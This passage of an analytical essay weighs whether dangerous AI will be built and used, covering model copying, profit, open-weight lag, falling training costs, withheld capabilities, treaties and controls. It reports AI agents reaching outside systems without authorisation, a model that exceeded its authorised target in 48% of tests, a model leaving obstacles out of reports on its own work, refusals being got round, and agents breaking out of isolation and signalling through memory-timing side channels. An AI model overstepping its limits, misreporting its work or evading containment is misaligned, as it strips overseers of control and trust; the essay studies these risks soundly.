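Duplicating an AI model only requires copying a file, whereas a state that wants a second nuclear warhead needs more uranium or plutonium and another round of skilled work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a cheap hard drive. Running the copy costs more because the weights have to fit in the memory of fast chips. A model of that size needs roughly one server with eight of the best chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy but far less to rent for a few hours.

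A model's abilities can also spread while its weights stay secret, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that more groups were trying to distil its models.

### Profit and ordinary use

Nuclear weapons earn nothing, so a government builds them only if it wants them enough to pay for them, whereas companies build AI models to sell. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record for a first sale of shares, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Few of the buyers can have wanted the company's models to do harm. The prospect of raising this much money makes building likely even without a war, a feared rival or a malicious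 builder. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of building and a 10% chance of use once built, profit would push the 30% towards 100%, but we can't use it to estimate the 10%.

In artificial intelligence, the dangerous ability often comes with the profitable one. A nuclear power station, by contrast, can help a bomb programme but cannot itself be set off like a bomb. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that the company's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated high in severity, and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Defenders use such attacks to learn which flaws matter, but an intruder could use the same ones.

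A government may benefit from nuclear warheads it never detonates, because they can deter attack, but a company gains nothing from an AI model it never runs. People use AI models constantly, and some of that use is harmful. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a day, and one in ten million seeks serious help with a crime. A safeguard that stops 99% of those 100 requests lets one through each day, or ten if use grows tenfold. Some harmful use is then close to certain, but it is unclear how bad the worst of it will be, and a long record of petty fraud is weak evidence about that.

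### Harm that nobody chose

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI alone told more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Aristotle's doctor poisons a patient only if she wants or chooses to. In these cases engineers chose to run an agent and gave it a task, but as far as anyone has shown, no person chose the intrusion. An intrusion like this also differs from a warhead exploding because a switch fails, since an agent, unlike a broken switch, can try another way around an obstacle.

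Harmful use of AI can happen in two ways. Somebody may run a system in order to do harm, or a system may do harm while somebody runs it for another purpose. Prison sentences, taboos and threats of retaliation reduce only the risk from people who mean harm. The risk of unintended harm depends on how often systems cause it and how many systems people run.

Developers have started to measure how often models exceed their authority. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond what it is authorised to do. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but GPT-6 Astra's real failure rate could still be above zero. Even a model that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could have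 a failure rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over millions of runs, a rate far below 1% would still produce many failures. The improvement also did not resolve the problem for later models, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

Training makes building an AI system harder to separate from using it. A weapons laboratory can assemble a bomb without setting it off, but developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so an agent acts, and can do damage, before it is finished.

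### How fast the ability spreads

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights secret, while some others, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines the results of many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate from an earlier period was three months and 7 points. Its *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag, of about seven months, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

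Test scores can overstate the ability of a model trained for the tests, so practical work is a useful check. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used the famous Chinese model R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. By August 2026, they judged that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

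Four months is a short lead for anyone who hopes to withhold an ability. But that lag is measured between releases, and companies also have models they haven't released. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders get a comparable model about seven months after the laboratory first had it. The lag also depends on a few developers who spend heavily on training and then publish the weights. If they stopped, the best published weights would fall further behind each month.

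Cheaper training would bring in new developers even if nobody released model weights. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better methods and data, but estimates of the rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes the standard estimate as threefold a year. That figure comes from a 2024 study that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on one scale. They found a faster rate, commonly given as about sixfold, though they call their results broadly consistent with earlier work. The MIRI analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and estimates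 a rate between 16-fold and 60-fold.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and hardware prices stay the same. The cost of reaching the same ability later would be:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $0.5 million | 2.6 years |
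| 16-fold | $6 million | $24,000 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $460 | 1.1 years |

Hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check compliance with a treaty on AI, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, the $3.7 million would fall to about $1.7 million in three years.

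The last row of the table is hard to believe as a forecast. It implies that a teenager with a summer job could afford to train a model that had cost a large company $100 million three years earlier. The MIRI figure measures catch-up, the fall in computation between a leading model and the later model that matches it using the least computation. A later developer can learn from the leader's published ideas and train on its model's answers, so catching up can take much less computation than getting there first. That doesn't mean the same rate could continue for years. Even so, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

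GPT-2, an older model, gives a lower figure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated in January 2026 that OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019. By then he could match it for about $73. That is roughly a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, and some improvements help large models more, so this figure may understate the rate for recent models. Epoch AI's review of the evidence concludes that the computing requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

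These figures also leave out most of what a new developer has to pay for. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, reported a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run of an earlier model in 2024, but that excluded research, failed experiments and staff. A newcomer with $5.6 million and no experienced engineers would be like Iraq before 1991, which had good equipment but too few people who knew how to use it.

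A given ability gets cheaper very quickly, but the cost of building frontier models, the most capable at any time, keeps rising. Each generation has used more chips and more electricity than the last. A single Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company supplies, and the largest data centres need as much power as a city. Only a handful of developers can compete at the frontier.

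Which trend matters more depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen that no vaccine stops will be just as dangerous when it is old and cheap, and the number of people who have it will keep growing, as the argument from many actors requires. In computer security, defenders with a better model can repair flaws before attackers with an older model find them, so the four-month lag protects people who install the repairs.

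### What companies built and held back

In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena, but the company declined to offer even a public demonstration while it considered the risks. Two of the engineers behind Meena, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for the release of its successor and left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. Google's caution had delayed its product by about three years, but that caution ended soon after a rival released one. Google had also been protecting its reputation and its search business, so the case doesn't show how long a purely ethical objection would have lasted.

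In 2011 Eric Schmidt, until recently Google's chief executive, said that the company had built technology for identifying people from photographs and had decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. Google doesn't appear to have reversed that decision, but others had the capability within about eight years. A small start-up, Clearview AI, collected some three billion photographs from the internet and wrote face-matching software with the help of published research. By early 2020 more than 600 police forces and other agencies had tried it, according to the journalist Kashmir Hill, who revealed the company's existence in the *New York Times*. A lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law later put some limits on its use. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United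 States.

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In August, two graduate students announced that they had reproduced it with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay was probably unnecessary for that model, though nobody could have been sure of this in advance.

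In 2026 companies more often released a model but withheld some of its capabilities. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September but kept its strongest security functions for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to then extend access to customers of Daybreak Blue, the part of its security programme for defenders.

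That boundary has held for some months, but it keeps widening to admit more users. In August, OpenAI limited an earlier security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 5 November, OpenAI opened that model to every customer of Daybreak Red, its tier for people with permission to test systems by attacking them. It also gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few of those customers that day and promised it to the rest within weeks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI began with a few customers because the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused.

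Less than two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to all its paying customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that the company was now openly selling comparable abilities. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also tightened the default limits so much that the new model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. In an internal test, the new model ran code of its choice through known browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

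PYMNTS is right about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, and Infobae is right about what an ordinary customer can get from it. The two differ because the model refuses some requests. In early tests it resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than its predecessor had, and OpenAI then adjusted the limits. Users can more easily reach an ability in a deployed model that refuses to provide it than in a model the company has never deployed.

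Restrictions also hinder the people they are meant to help. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is strongest where open models are nearly as good as the restricted one. If OpenAI withholds an ability that nobody else has, that can still allow time for repairs.

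OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after a delay of nearly two months. The faults that prompted the delay were only partly fixed. The new model still had trouble reporting on its own work, and was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met, according to Infobae. It was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

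Pauses in training have been shorter still. After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It stopped again after finding a problem on 20 September and restarted on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Since restarting, it has trained its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

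In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it loosened the pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Even so, on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in its own AI research. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

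The six-week delay is real and, by Amodei's account, costly. But it is less than half the four-month lag of open models, and a company can drop a voluntary delay. The February change matters more for a forecast, because a company that promises to pause only when it is well ahead is not bound by that promise when competition is closest.

Of these cases, only Google's restraint on face search lasted for many years, and even there another company supplied the technology. The list may be biased, though, because outsiders would probably never have heard of a capability that every company able to build it had quietly decided against. Even a short delay can be useful, since in computer security a few weeks can be enough to repair a flaw.

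### Whether anyone can stop it

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. They point out that different people have often made the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that technologies appear once their ingredients exist and that no single inventor matters much. Like Dafoe, they also rely on competition between groups. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so the conclusion suits their business, though it may still be true.

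Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little. It is weaker evidence that everyone together could not refuse, because in most of those cases nobody had asked them to. For example, no treaty banned the telephone when two inventors raced to patent it. Frontier AI also needs a supply chain that runs through a few companies, which gives governments a means of control they never had over most inventions. Profit and falling costs still make it plausible that AI in general will be built if it can be. A prediction that a particular dangerous system will be built needs further argument and a date by which to expect it.

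Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think everyone could and must refuse to build AI systems much more capable than people at nearly everything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems by training instead of designing them, and so can't reliably choose what the systems will pursue. They argue that such a capable system would pursue something its developers didn't intend, and would kill everyone in the process. They want an international treaty that stops this work everywhere, with inspections of any group of more than about eight top chips, limits on research into more efficient methods, and force as a last resort against a country that breaks the rules.

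On this view, possessing very capable AI is nearly as bad as using it, because the chance of catastrophe once it is built is close to 100%. Building it would then be the only step left to control. The view depends on a claim about how these systems would behave, which would not carry over to bombs or other dangerous technologies. Critics who reject that claim can accept that someone will build very capable AI and still expect people to control it.

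The treaty would be harder to keep if dangerous training runs came to need less computation. Suppose such a run needs 50,000 chips for three months. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, eight chips of the same type could do the run in the same time after about eight years. If it falls to a sixth each year, they could do so after about five. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, have also asked whether secret training spread over many places could defeat such a treaty, according to its list of publications.

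In "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies, and cooperation between governments. In his November essay, which KTVU quotes, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

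Only the point about authoritarian states bears on whether stopping is feasible, and it assumes that those states would continue alone. The other points are reasons not to want a stop. If Anthropic stopped by itself, rivals would very likely continue, so Amodei's claim is well supported for a single company. Applied to a verified agreement between the United States and China, the claim is a guess about how two governments would act. Amodei knows the industry well, but he also runs a company that a general stop would ruin.

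Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a mocking summary of her report, some of them want to stop training new models entirely, while others think they can solve the problem of control. The summary also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called in November for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well the laboratories understood their models' behaviour.

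The American government has refused to slow development. In late September 2026 President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to stifle AI. He signed an agreement with leading AI companies, but it relies on them to police themselves and nobody can enforce it in court. Supporters of this policy fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down, the same reasoning that leads both states to build in the two-player game. The refusal makes a treaty much less likely while it lasts, but a later president or a bad enough accident could change the policy.

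### Methods, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that whoever builds the most capable models will quickly transform the world with them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies make with those methods, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that although methods can improve in months, adoption takes decades because organisations have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and learn where a tool fails. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to redesign their factories around it.

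The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is one test of this. In July 2026, 22% of firms said they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. If the share keeps growing by four points every eight months, it will reach half of all firms in a little under five years. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, that would take about three and a half years. Either pace is far slower than the improvement in models, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

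The survey gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and it counts a firm as a user whether the firm uses AI to rewrite an occasional email or to run its whole business. Adoption was also very fast in some places, which the average doesn't show. Programmers took up AI so quickly that Anthropic's yearly revenue passed $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and the companies that build AI now use it in their own research. If AI helps them build better AI faster, slow adoption elsewhere won't slow the development of the methods.

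Slow adoption also offers little protection against deliberate harm. Criminals can skip the testing, staff training and legal review that a hospital needs before it uses a new tool. Attackers may therefore be among the first to adopt new tools, and the institutions that most need better defences among the last. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, and the trial with novices in a biology laboratory gives this some support. They recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands, which they think would fail and would concentrate power. That advice makes sense where defenders can keep up, but it is much less reassuring if a single successful attack could kill millions.

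### What each control acts on

Governments and companies can act at several points between an idea and its harmful use:

| Control | Step it acts on | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on publishing research | Theoretical knowledge and some know-how | Independent discovery, staff who change employers |
| Limits on chips | Capability to build, and the scale of use | Smuggling, renting, cheaper training |
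| Security for weights | Possession | Theft, distillation |
| Limits on release | Deployment | Internal use, another developer's release |
| Refusals, monitoring and isolation | Use | Tricks that defeat refusals, agents that escape |

Controls on research come too late for the basic methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it can't be made secret again. Leading companies have since stopped describing how they train their best models, mainly to keep ahead of each other. This is more secrecy than Szilard could persuade his colleagues to accept, but engineers still take what they know to their next employer. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent gains in efficiency may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a rule against publishing algorithms would miss much of the progress.

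Chips are easier to count than ideas, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Such limits slow the training of new models and reduce how many copies of a model someone can run at once. But as methods become more efficient, developers can do more with the same chips, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors would have to monitor an ever larger amount of hardware. However, a University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest advances in algorithms needed a great deal of computing to develop and test. If that continues to hold, limits on chips would also slow the discovery of better methods, and training costs would fall less quickly.

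Securing a model's weights can keep a dangerous model from thieves who couldn't train one themselves, though it does not stop a rival from training its own. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to set up new computing systems that protect its weights better, according to Scripps News. Such security no longer helps once another developer has published a model of similar ability. If ten developers can each release one, whether it gets released depends on the developer most optimistic about the results, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

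A release is easiest to reverse while a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can withdraw a function in an afternoon. Limits on release don't cover what the company does with the model internally. Amodei now wants stronger risk assessment requirements that would include internal models, and mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. His 14-day wait before a new model helps with research also applies to internal deployment.

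Isolation is meant to contain an AI agent even if it oversteps. OpenAI tested its isolation by telling other agents to break out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service they examined, according to Business Standard. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, without a network connection or a shared file, according to The Hans India. OpenAI has since repaired the weaknesses it found, though a more capable model might find others.
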